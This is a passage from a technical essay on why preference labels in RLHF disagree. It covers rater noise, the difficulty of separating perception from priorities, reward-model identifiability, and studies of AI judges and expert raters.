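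People's moral choices change about as often. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in each of three to five sessions, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. Depending on the comparison, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. People changed their answers more when several considerations favored each patient than when nearly all favored one. Everyone in the analysis had passed every attention check, so obvious carelessness is not the main explanation.

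*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that only five of 52 people answered all repeated scenarios the same way every time. But answers were much more stable for uncontroversial scenarios than for controversial ones. This could be because people construct answers to hard questions, but a simpler explanation is that they find some choices close.

Some changes in a rater's choices may be improvements. Keswani and colleagues report that some participants seemed to rely on fewer considerations as the study went on, while others varied without a clear pattern. A developer would want to keep changes that came from reflection and ignore those that came from fatigue, but may not be able to tell them apart from the choices alone.

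### Weak preferences

A person with a stable but weak preference will also contradict themselves. Suppose someone chooses A over B 75% of the time. Two of their choices match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so their answer changes on 37.5% of repeats even though their preference for A stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices can be reasonable, but they worry that a standard reward model would also treat a non-attitude as a very weak preference.

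Repeating each item once can't distinguish weak preferences on every item from no preference on some. If raters contradict themselves on 25% of items, they may lean toward one answer on every item and choose it about 85% of the time, or they may have firm views on half the items and pick at random on the rest. A third rating doesn't help, because all three answers would match on 62.5% of items in both cases. A fourth helps only slightly, since all four would match on 53% of items in the first case and 56% in the second.

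### A ceiling on stable differences

Repeated labels from the same rater put an upper limit on how much of the disagreement between raters can come from lasting differences, even when they don't show why an answer changed. If one person often gives two different answers to the same item, two people with identical views will often disagree too.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that raters 1 and 2 choose A on a given occasion, and assume that each choice is independent of the last. The raters disagree with probability

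p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Rater 1 gives two different answers on two occasions with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and rater 2 with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). The average of these is

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (p₁ − p₂)². This excess is zero when the raters' probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge. It includes every stable difference between the raters, whether in what they notice, how they read the question, what threshold they apply or what they value. Dividing the excess by the total disagreement gives the largest share of disagreement that stable differences can explain.

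A similar result holds for three or more labels, so we can apply it to the averages that Abercrombie and colleagues report:

| Task | Two raters disagree | One rater changes answer | Excess | Largest stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 points | 19% |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 points | 15% |
| Entailment | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 points | 34% |
| Anaphora | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 points | 18% |
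| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 7.5 points | 23% |

On these items, stable differences of all kinds explain at most about 23% of the disagreement. The stable share was largest for entailment, which sounds more like a question of logic, rather than for offensiveness, where one might expect values to matter most. These numbers are rough because they come from 16 raters and deliberately difficult items, and they may not carry over to comparisons of chatbot answers.

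The ceiling is informative only if enough time passes between ratings. People who remember their first answer may simply repeat it, which makes them look more stable than they are and sets the ceiling too high. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that different people's scores for the same answer to the same prompt were 35.4 points apart on average, compared with 5.8 when one person scored identical answers. But in nearly all of the one-person repeats, the rater scored identical answers to a single prompt in the same turn, so the comparison may overstate the room for large, stable differences between people.

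A low ceiling also doesn't mean that raters are alike. If one rater chooses A 75% of the time and another chooses it 25% of the time, they lean in opposite directions, but the ceiling on their disagreement is only 40%. With one label from each, a developer could easily miss the difference or get it backwards. Several labels from each rater on the same item, collected on different days, would make the difference much clearer.

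## Can labels alone separate perception from priorities?

Repeating an item shows whether a rater's choice is stable, but not why the rater made it. Even if every rater were perfectly consistent and labeled millions of pairs, their choices would fit many combinations of perceptions and priorities. Statisticians would call these perceptions and priorities unidentified, meaning that different values predict exactly the same data, so collecting more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

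### The same choices from different causes

In the two-stage model, a rater's choice depends on the score w·d. Suppose one rater perceives differences in accuracy and detail of d = (−1, +1) and has priorities w = (2, 1), while another perceives d = (−2, +1) and has priorities w = (1, 1). Both scores are −2 + 1 = −1, so both raters choose B. If the second rater always perceives differences in accuracy as twice as large as the first rater does, but gives accuracy half the weight, the two will make the same choice on every pair.

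A researcher could ask experts to rate the attributes of each answer, then estimate from each rater's choices how much weight they give each attribute. But anything that makes a rater worse at perceiving an attribute will also lower the estimated weight. Suppose a rater gives accuracy a weight of 2 and compares pairs of answers that differ only in that one contains a false claim. If the rater notices every false claim, they choose the accurate answer σ(2) ≈ 88% of the time. If they notice only half of the false claims, they choose it 88% of the time when they notice and 50% when they don't, or 69% overall. An attentive rater with a weight of only 0.8 would also choose it 69% of the time, so the researcher would conclude that the inattentive rater cares less than half as much about accuracy as they do.

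Mixing easy and hard items can help separate the two. An inattentive rater should do better when the false claims are obvious, while a rater who cares little about accuracy should not. This test is valid only if the rater's priorities are the same for both kinds of item and the obvious errors aren't also the more serious ones.

### Any reward can fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider a system that tries to infer a person's reward R, which is what the person wants, from the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation. A "planner" p stands for all the reasoning, including mistakes and biases, that turns wants into actions, so p(R) = π. The system is given π exactly and has to work out both p and R.

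Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner fits. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. For preference data, the policy is the list of choices that a rater would make on all possible pairs. At least three extreme explanations fit any such list:

- The rater wants nothing in particular and would make these choices regardless.
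- The rater wants exactly the answers they choose and never makes a mistake.
- The rater wants the opposite of what they choose and always gets it wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The extreme explanations are among the simplest because they need little more than the list of choices, whereas a realistic explanation also has to describe the person's particular biases. Every explanation also has a counterpart of similar complexity with the opposite reward, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged. These results are partly informal, since a program's length depends on the programming language and researchers haven't agreed on what makes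 a language reasonable.

The reliability models described earlier allow the same reversal. In the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability β_j for each rater, changing the sign of every reward and every β_j leaves all the probabilities the same. In the Dawid-Skene example, the three raters' agreement rates fit accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, but they also fit 10%, 40% and 40%. An analyst rules out the second set by assuming that raters do better than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, meaning that they concern what people want or how well people reason, and that observation alone cannot establish them.

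Learning what people want may still be possible despite the theorem. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share some normative assumptions. These assumptions can rule out absurd explanations, such as that raters always choose the answer they like least, but they may not be enough to choose between ordinary ones. For example, rater 2 missed a false claim and rater 3 accepted one for the sake of detail, and the two behaviors are equally normal.

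### Taste and consistency in economics

Economists who study consumer choices have a similar problem. Their models give each person a set of tastes, such as how much price and quality matter, and a "scale", which measures how closely the person's choices follow the attributes in the model. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, show that the choices depend only on scale multiplied by taste. If each rater has their own priorities w_j as well as a reliability β_j, which plays the part of scale, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

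P(A over B) = σ(β_j(w_j·d))

A rater with consistency β_j = 2 and priorities of 2 for accuracy and 1 for detail will make the same choices as one with β_j = 1 and priorities of 4 and 2. If the researcher knows what both raters perceive, they can infer from the labels that each rater counts accuracy twice as heavily as detail, but not whether a rater cares strongly about both or is just consistent.

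Some economists have tried to separate scale from tastes by letting each vary randomly across a population. Hess and Rose argue that these models only describe the same variation in a different way, and that any improvement in fit comes from allowing more flexible patterns of variation, not from isolating scale.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, illustrate this with people choosing energy-efficient appliances. People who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to attractive financing, which creates a positive correlation between the two tastes. If people who dislike borrowing also want rebates, that creates a negative correlation. Differences in scale add another positive correlation, because they make all of a person's coefficients larger or smaller together. A researcher who estimates an overall correlation of 0.3 can't tell from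 the choices how much each of these contributed.

One popular model, the generalized multinomial logit, usually assumes that scale is the only source of correlation between tastes. Five attributes give ten pairs of tastes that could be correlated, but the model describes them all with a single number. That number reflects correlation from any source, so a significant estimate isn't evidence that people differ in scale. Similarly, if raters with large weights for accuracy also had large weights for detail, a researcher couldn't conclude that those raters were more careful, because they might just want both.

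Linking scale to people's measured characteristics avoids part of the problem, but Hess and Rose warn that researchers can still mistake differences in taste for differences in scale. The warning applies to Liu, Lu and Sun's PRISM analysis, which linked reliability to characteristics such as familiarity with language models. Hess and Rose think taste and scale can be separated when scale affects a second kind of measurement besides the choices.

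Scale also depends on what the model leaves out. If the model doesn't include friendliness, a rater who always prefers the friendlier answer will look erratic. Repeated items would help distinguish this rater from a careless one.

### Rewards with a mean and a spread

Distributional reward models, which give each output a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, have more to estimate from the same comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two changes leave every predicted choice as it was:

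1. Adding the same number to every mean, because the model uses only the difference μ_A − μ_B.
2. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number, because it cancels in (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²).

A fitted standard deviation of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning.

The paper's solution is to add two "anchor" questions about each output on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the rewards an output needs for a yes to the first and second question. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of people who answer yes, then

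q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁) / σ) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂) / σ)

Write z₁ and z₂ for z(q₁) and z(q₂), using the inverse of Φ again. The equations become μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose τ₁ = 0 and τ₂ = 2. If 84% of people find output A acceptable and 16% find it good, then z₁ ≈ 1 and z₂ ≈ −1, so A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures for output B are 69% and 31%, then z₁ ≈ 0.5 and z₂ ≈ −0.5, so B has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. People comparing A with B would split evenly, and only their answers to the anchor questions would show that opinions of B vary more.

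This solution assumes that everyone means the same thing by "acceptable" and "good". The veterinary experts in VETSCORE used different thresholds even on a scale with defined levels. If raters' thresholds vary with a standard deviation of 1, an output with a true spread of 1 will seem to have a spread of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4.

In the paper's experiments on real preference data, the researchers made the anchor answers by cutting scores from other reward models or AI judges at two points. The method beat the alternatives on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, and in a simulation it recovered both the means and the spreads. But a single automatic score doesn't show how much people would disagree about an output, so the better performance on real data doesn't prove that the estimated spreads match human disagreement.

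Even a correct spread doesn't show whether raters differed in perception or in priorities. In the necklace example, raters 4 and 5 differed in what they perceived and raters 6 and 7 in their priorities, but each pair's scores were +1 and −1, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both pairs would also give the same answers to the anchor questions.

### Why a threshold is ambiguous

Signal detection theory measures sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) separately. But Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that it can be wrong to read d′ as perception and c as the rater's decision about where to draw the line.

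Their example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outward and shorter if they point inward. They simulated ten observers who judged whether lines of 5 or 7 cm were "short" or "long". Each observer's impression of a line's length varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the observer called a line long if it seemed longer than 6 cm. The researchers modeled the illusion purely as a change in how long the lines looked, yet this changed c but not d′.

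Without the illusion, these observers would call 80% of the long lines and 20% of the short ones "long". If outward tails made every line look 0.8 cm longer, the figures would rise to 93% and 43%. They would rise to the same values if the lines looked their true length but the observers lowered their threshold from 6 to 5.2 cm. Both cases give d′ ≈ 1.67 and c ≈ −0.67, because c measures only where the threshold lies relative to the two curves, and moving both curves to the right changes that position just as moving the threshold to the left does.

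Witt and colleagues built the perceptual effect into their simulation, so the result shows a limit of the measures and isn't evidence about eyesight. They describe an exception for tasks where people detect whether anything is there at all, such as a faint flash. In those tasks, a perceptual bias may affect only the trials with a flash, and it would then appear in d′. Judging outputs is different because even a harmless output can look more or less alarming.

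Rater B, who flags outputs readily, could therefore have reached the same threshold in several ways:

| Explanation | How B might differ from rater A | What might change B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Considers a miss about eight times as bad as a false alarm | A policy on how to weigh the two errors |
| Beliefs about frequency | Thinks harmful outputs are about eight times as common as harmless ones | Learning that the two are equally common |
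| Perception | Sees every output as about one standard deviation more harmful | Practice with feedback |

A mixture of the two also fits. B might consider a miss twice as bad and think harmful outputs are four times as common, which together give a factor of 2 × 4 = 8.

The spread of the evidence also affects where raters set their thresholds. Rahnev (2021) linked differences in people's thresholds to differences in how they encode sensory evidence. Suppose a rater considers both errors equally bad and knows that half the outputs are harmful. As with rater A, harmful outputs produce 2 units more evidence on average, but for this rater their evidence has twice the standard deviation of the evidence from harmless ones. The best single threshold is then about 1.24 units above the harmless mean, instead of the 1 unit that would be best if the spreads were equal. With this threshold, the rater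 flags 65% of harmful outputs and 11% of harmless ones. The standard formulas, which assume equal spreads, give c ≈ 0.43, which makes the rater look reluctant to report harm when the higher threshold is only an adjustment to noisier evidence.

Experiments can sometimes separate a perceptual bias from a bias toward one response. In *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, people used left and right keys to report which way a striped pattern leaned from vertical. They judged the tilt relative to an imagined point at the top on some trials and at the bottom on others, so the same tilt required opposite keys. Someone who saw vertical patterns as tilted would switch keys when the instructions changed, while someone who favored the right key would keep pressing it. About half the participants had only sensory biases, and most of the rest had both kinds.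 On average, the sensory biases were about three times as large as the biases toward one key.

A developer could try something similar by asking "Is this output harmful?" about some items and "Is this output safe?" about others. A rater with a habit of answering yes would flag more outputs under the first wording. But none of the three explanations for rater B involves such a habit, so in all three, B would tend to call the same outputs harmful under the first wording and unsafe under the second.

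Even studies of simple perception need an assumption to isolate what the senses contribute. *Individuals with autism spectrum disorder have altered visual encoding capacity* isolates this contribution by analyzing the errors in people's estimates of what they saw. The method assumes that the steps between sensing and responding add no noise that depends on the image. It also requires a true value to compare the estimates with, which researchers have for the angle of a line but not for how offensive a joke is.

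### Beliefs about the model being trained

Raters may also consider what a model will do after it has learned from their labels. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly and worse for one that makes mistakes. Their preference model has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but it scores each action by how well things would turn out if the car then drove as the rater expects.

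Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 1, a crash is worth −1 and the safe road is worth 0. If a rater expects a crash with probability q, the cliff road is worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. A rater who thinks q is 0.2 values it at 0.6 and prefers it. One who thinks q is 0.6 values it at −0.2 and prefers the safe road. A rater who thinks q is 0.4 but considers a crash twice as bad also values the cliff road at 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The last two raters give the same label, so it doesn't show whether a rater distrusts the car or especially fears accidents.

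To test whether such beliefs matter, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for mistakes.

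After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group, and the analysis used only answers they gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no introductory video.

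The crash might have made participants care more about safety as well as lowering their opinion of the car. Written comments collected after the videos suggest that opinions of the car's skill fell, but they don't rule out a change in priorities.

More accurate beliefs don't always produce better training data. Dandekar and colleagues trained a simulated agent to cross a grid with a cliff, using labels that assumed different levels of skill. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels based on its true skill led to a higher average score than labels that assumed perfect control (−7.36 compared with −8.45). When it moved at random a tenth of the time, labels that assumed perfect control did better (3.11 compared with 1.47).

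### When values shape what people see

The two-stage model treats perceptions and priorities as separate quantities, but a rater's values may influence what they perceive. Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2009), in *Whose Eyes are You Going to Believe?*, studied reactions to a video from the US Supreme Court case *Scott v. Harris*, about a police chase that left a driver paralyzed. Most of the justices thought the video clearly showed that the driver had endangered the public. Most of the study's more than 1,000 participants agreed, but those with egalitarian and communal values tended to see less danger and to blame the police more. This is only a correlation, and people with different values may also have had different experiences of the police.

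Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues used an experiment to rule out some of these alternatives in *They Saw a Protest* (2012). Participants watched a video of a demonstration. Half believed the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic, and the other half believed they were opposing the US military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay service members outside a recruitment center. Participants played jurors in a lawsuit against the police for breaking up the protest (Cultural Cognition Project, *I see "They Saw a Protest"*). The police claimed the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked access to a building.

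Participants who believed the same story but had opposing cultural outlooks disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. So did participants who shared an outlook but believed different stories. Everyone saw the same demonstration, so differences in the footage can't explain these disagreements.

It is less certain that the participants' values changed what they saw. As jurors, they knew these facts could decide the case, so some may have reported whatever supported the side they favored. Others may have filled in unclear moments with their expectations of how each kind of protester behaves, which are beliefs about the world rather than values. A politically charged lawsuit may also be a poor guide to how people judge a chatbot's recipe or travel advice.

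If the same thing happens with AI outputs, d_j partly depends on w_j. A rater who cares deeply about animals may perceive more cruelty in an answer about disciplining a pet than another rater does. A researcher who measured both quantities would find them correlated, but wouldn't know how much the two raters' perceptions would still differ if they had the same values.

### Data that can separate the causes

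Researchers can resolve many of these ambiguities by collecting more than choices, although every kind of extra data leaves something open:

| Extra data | What it helps to distinguish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reference items | Low sensitivity from an unusual threshold | Why the threshold is unusual |
| Separate attribute ratings | Different perceptions from different priorities | Whether the rater's values or overall impression influenced the ratings |
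| Two anchor questions per output | A high average reward from a small spread | What causes the spread |
| Stated probabilities | How likely harm seems from how bad each error seems | Whether the output or a general expectation of harm made it seem likely |
| Varied payoffs | A threshold set by the costs of errors from a perceptual bias | Whether a rater who doesn't respond cares about the payoffs |
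| Repeats | Lasting differences from occasion noise | The cause of a lasting difference |
| Correction and a second judgment | Missing information from settled priorities | Whether the rater believed the correction |

Stated probabilities would be especially useful for rater B. Flagging an output that is harmful with probability p is worthwhile when p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA, or equivalently when p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M). For someone who considers a miss eight times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 1/9, or about 11%. If B's values explain the threshold, B should call a borderline output about 11% likely to be harmful and flag it anyway. If B instead overestimates how common harm is, or sees every output as more harmful, B should call the same output about 50% likely to be harmful. Telling B that half the outputs are harmful could then help show whether B misjudges how common harm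 is or sees each output as more harmful. People may give careless or rounded probabilities, but researchers can check them against reference items.

A developer could test the threshold directly by paying raters for correct labels and deducting the same amount for either error. If B's flagging then fell to rater A's level, how bad B had considered each error would be a likely explanation for the original threshold. People adjust their thresholds to circumstances. In one experiment in *Task-irrelevant stimuli reliably boost phasic pupil-linked arousal*, participants looking for faint patterns were less reluctant to report one when patterns appeared on 60% of trials than on 40%.

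But payoffs may alter perception too. *Moment-to-moment neural variability uniquely tracks decision bias shifts* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2020) describes earlier brain recordings which showed that adopting a bias changes how sensory regions accumulate evidence. So a rater who starts flagging less might be processing the outputs differently as well as demanding stronger evidence.

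Correcting a rater's information comes closest to testing the difference between raters 2 and 3. The researcher points out the false claim, shows evidence against it and asks for a second choice. A comparison group should judge the same pairs twice without any correction, because some people change their answers anyway. If 40% of raters switch after a correction and 25% switch without one, the correction accounts for about 15 percentage points of the switching. Raters who don't switch may have firm priorities, or they may reject the correction, perhaps because of their values. Asking them to rate the answer's accuracy again would show which of them still believe the claim.

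## How much disagreement comes from perception and how much from priorities?

The *JudgeProfile* study by Cao and colleagues comes closest to measuring perception and priorities directly, because it collected judgments of separate attributes as well as overall choices.

### Shared perceptions, different choices

The researchers took 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and asked 21 language models which answer in each pair was better. In separate requests, they asked the same models which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy, verbosity and factual accuracy. They asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers, and kept a judgment only if the model named the same answer both times. This took 182.7 million requests.

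The two smallest models picked whichever answer came second about 80% of the time, so the main analysis leaves them out. When two of the other 19 judges chose the same winner, they agreed on 91.9% of the attributes that both had judged consistently. When they chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9%, a pattern Cao and colleagues call "hidden consensus".

In one example, a user asked for the best home workout routine. Answer A said it depends on the person and recommended seeing a doctor and a trainer, while answer B listed exercises. Eight judges preferred A and 11 preferred B. Yet all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent judgment about insightfulness found A more insightful.

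Cao and colleagues also looked at cases in which two judges had both judged at least 20 of the same attributes consistently and agreed on every one. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed about at least one attribute.

The researchers estimated each judge's priorities by fitting the weights w_j in the two-stage model. The average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.61. If all the judges had shared the same true weights, estimation error would have lowered that correlation only to about 0.94. Each judge's weights were also stable, with a reliability of at least 0.91 between estimates from separate halves of the data. The judge Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

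Differences in perception could have distorted these weights, so the researchers replaced every judge's attribute judgments with the majority's and refitted them. The average correlation was 0.58, and the model predicted the judges' choices about as well as before (82.0% compared with 82.2%). This is good evidence that AI judges have different and fairly stable priorities.

### Changing the weights

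If priorities matter, changing a judge's priorities should change how well it matches a dataset's labels. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments fixed and fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmark answers. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

More than a quarter of this gain came from one dataset, RM-Bench. In the pairs used, the right answer was always plain and the wrong one elaborate, so a judge could do well just by learning to prefer plain answers. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points. On HelpSteer2, the gain was only 0.11 points.

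Reweighting needs few labels. With 256 labels per dataset, it beat fine-tuning on all four models tested. With all the training labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four, perhaps because it can also change what a model perceives or let its priorities depend on the question.

The gain from reweighting doesn't measure how much disagreement comes from priorities, because new weights can also compensate for poor perception. An attribute that a judge perceives poorly will get a small weight, just as accuracy did for the inattentive rater in the previous section.

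### Seven people and 23 cases

The study also has a much smaller human part, in which seven people judged 23 pairs of answers. The AI judges had disagreed on 21 of these pairs, and the other two were controls. People first chose the better answer and then compared the answers on two or three attributes, with 55 attribute comparisons across the 23 pairs. On the 21 pairs where the AI judges had disagreed, two people agreed about an attribute 92.8% of the time but about the better answer only 57.6% of the time.

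These figures provide little evidence about ordinary feedback, because Cao and colleagues chose pairs with easily visible differences and also chose which attributes to ask about. They say the cases show that the pattern exists among people, but not how common it is. They also warn that choosing a winner first may have influenced the attribute judgments.

Raters can also agree on a few attributes and still perceive the answers differently. In one case, a user asked for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. Answer A explained that a language model has no concept of response time and offered instructions for setting an alarm. Answer B simply promised the reminder. All seven raters agreed that A was more open about its limitations and that B was more direct, but three preferred A and four preferred B.

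Nobody asked the raters whether B could keep its promise to send reminders. Someone who thought it could would have good reason to prefer B, and someone who knew that a chatbot can't send reminders without a timer would have good reason to prefer A. Better information might change the first person's choice, as it would for rater 2 in the original example. The AI judges' consensus on this case isn't reassuring either, since 20 of the 21 found B more "grounded", and judges can all agree about an attribute and still be wrong.

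### What the average hides

The 85.9% average covers attributes on which judges agreed almost completely and others on which they often disagreed. The table gives results for all 21 judges. The last column shows how often both judges gave a consistent judgment when they chose different winners.

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Both judged it consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
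| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Level of detail | 94.4% | 92.5% | 44.1% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% | 21.6% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% | 14.8% |

Judges nearly always agreed about which answer was longer or more detailed, whether or not they chose the same winner, so differences in how they perceived length can't explain much of their disagreement. Agreement about correctness was 26 percentage points lower when judges chose different winners, which is consistent with judges often disagreeing about the winner because they disagreed about which answer was right. An overall liking for one answer could also have influenced judgments of both correctness and the winner, even though the researchers asked for them separately.

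The attributes that mattered most to the judges' choices were also among those they disagreed about most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 76.8% of the time on the quarter of attributes with the largest weights, and 87.1% on the quarter with the smallest. The list also includes many similar attributes, such as depth, breadth, detail and elaboration, so one obvious difference between two answers can count as agreement several times.

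Keeping only consistent judgments raises the average too. When two of the 19 main judges chose different winners, both had a consistent judgment on just 22% of the attributes. With only the first of each judge's two answers, agreement was 76.5% for attributes and 76.7% for overall choices, so the hidden consensus disappeared. This comparison is arguably fairer, because the researchers collected each overall choice only once. But unfiltered judgments are noisier, which can hide real agreement.

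The 14.5% result has a similar problem. Cao and colleagues compared which answer had more of an attribute, but not how much more. Suppose two judges both give accuracy a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 2. One perceives a difference of −1 in accuracy and +1 in detail, while the other perceives −3 and +1. They agree on the direction of both differences, but their weighted scores are +1 and −1, so they choose different answers even though their priorities are identical.

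Cases without visible conflict over attributes also account for only about 15% of the disagreements. On average, two judges had 5,245 answer pairs without conflict and 17,329 with at least one. Pooled over all pairs of judges, the rate of choosing different winners was 11.5% in the first group and 19.7% in the second, or about 603 and 3,414 disagreements for an average pair of judges. In the other 85% of disagreements, the conflict might have caused the disagreement or might have been irrelevant to it.

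### Calculating each cause's share

An agreement rate doesn't show how much disagreement comes from perception and how much from priorities. Suppose two raters judge ten attributes and agree on nine. If the tenth is accuracy, and both care about it more than about the other nine combined, their one difference in perception could explain their entire disagreement.

A better method is to swap one component at a time. A researcher calculates whether one rater's choice would change if they had the other's perceptions but kept their own priorities, then does the same with the priorities swapped. In the original example, rater 1 noticed a false claim and chose answer B, while raters 2 and 3 chose the more detailed answer A. The table adds rater 8, who missed the claim and also cares more about detail than accuracy.

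| Compared with rater 1 | Rater 1 with the other's perceptions | Rater 1 with the other's priorities | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 2 | +1, chooses A | −1, still chooses B | Perception |
| Rater 3 | −1, still chooses B | +1, chooses A | Priorities |
| Rater 8 | +1, chooses A | +1, chooses A | Either would be enough |

In other cases, rater 1's choice would change only if both swaps were made together. A simple rule is to count these cases, and those where either swap alone is enough, as half perception and half priorities. If 40 of 100 disagreements were due to perception, 35 were due to priorities and 25 were mixed, perception would account for 52.5% and priorities for 47.5%.

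The calculation requires attribute ratings on a common scale. Without one, swapping perceptions could seem to matter even for two raters who always make the same choices. It also requires repeated judgments, because otherwise some of the random variation in a rater's judgments from one occasion to another would count as perception or priorities.

In a related experiment by Cao and colleagues, a model using a judge's own attribute judgments and weights reproduced 82.2% of that judge's choices. Replacing the attribute judgments lowered this to 73.9%, while replacing the weights with those of one other judge lowered it only to 79.9%. This seems to suggest that perception matters more, contrary to the impression that hidden consensus gives, though Cao and colleagues warn that the two drops don't show how much each cause contributes, because the replacements were not equally large. The experiment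 also covered all choices, not just those on which judges disagreed.

### Psychiatrists with different standards

Studies of experts can show whether disagreement persists among people with similar training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists each rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, they scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

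The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses:

ICC = V_responses / (V_responses + V_raters + V_residual)

V_responses is the variance between responses, V_raters is the variance from some raters giving higher scores in general, and V_residual covers everything else, including disagreements about particular responses and occasion noise. Suppose two raters score three responses 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 5. The ICC is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0) ≈ 0.67, even though both raters rank the responses in the same order. A low ICC can therefore reflect different standards as well as different perceptions.

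The ICC ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries, which measured how clearly a response stated the chatbot's limitations. Expert C gave 92% of the responses a 2 for boundaries, while Expert A spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. In an interview, Expert C said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

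Both experts could presumably see whether a response contained such a reminder, so they seem to have applied different standards to the same text. Jafari and colleagues consider this a conflict of values that more training wouldn't resolve. That may be true of the underlying question, but the labels could still become more consistent if the instructions required an explicit reminder for a score above 2. Both experts could then check for one, even if Expert A thought the rule was wrong.

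Some reasons the experts gave concern beliefs rather than values. Expert B pointed out that raters have to imagine who will receive a response and may imagine different people. If one psychiatrist pictures a user with a supportive family and another pictures a user who is alone, they could disagree about whether a response is safe even though they care equally about the user. Telling raters more about the user could reduce that disagreement.

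The scores for potential harm don't show whether Expert C perceived more danger than the other experts, because Jafari and colleagues describe the scale inconsistently. In one place 5 is the best score on every factor, and in another it is the most harmful. Expert C gave the highest average scores for severity (4.73) and likelihood (4.78) of harm, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as perceiving more danger. If 5 was the best score, Expert C perceived the least harm.

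The experts disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. For these responses, their scores differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for responses that might punish behavior related to ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the experts tolerated different amounts of risk. The study can't rule out occasion noise, because each expert rated each response only once. The interviews took place after the ratings, so the experts may have described their general principles rather than what decided each score.

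### Readers who disagreed about everything

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) is mainly about whether models trained to reason write better stories, but its data can also be used to compare perceptions and priorities. Seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. For each pair, they chose the story with more authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and then the one they preferred overall.

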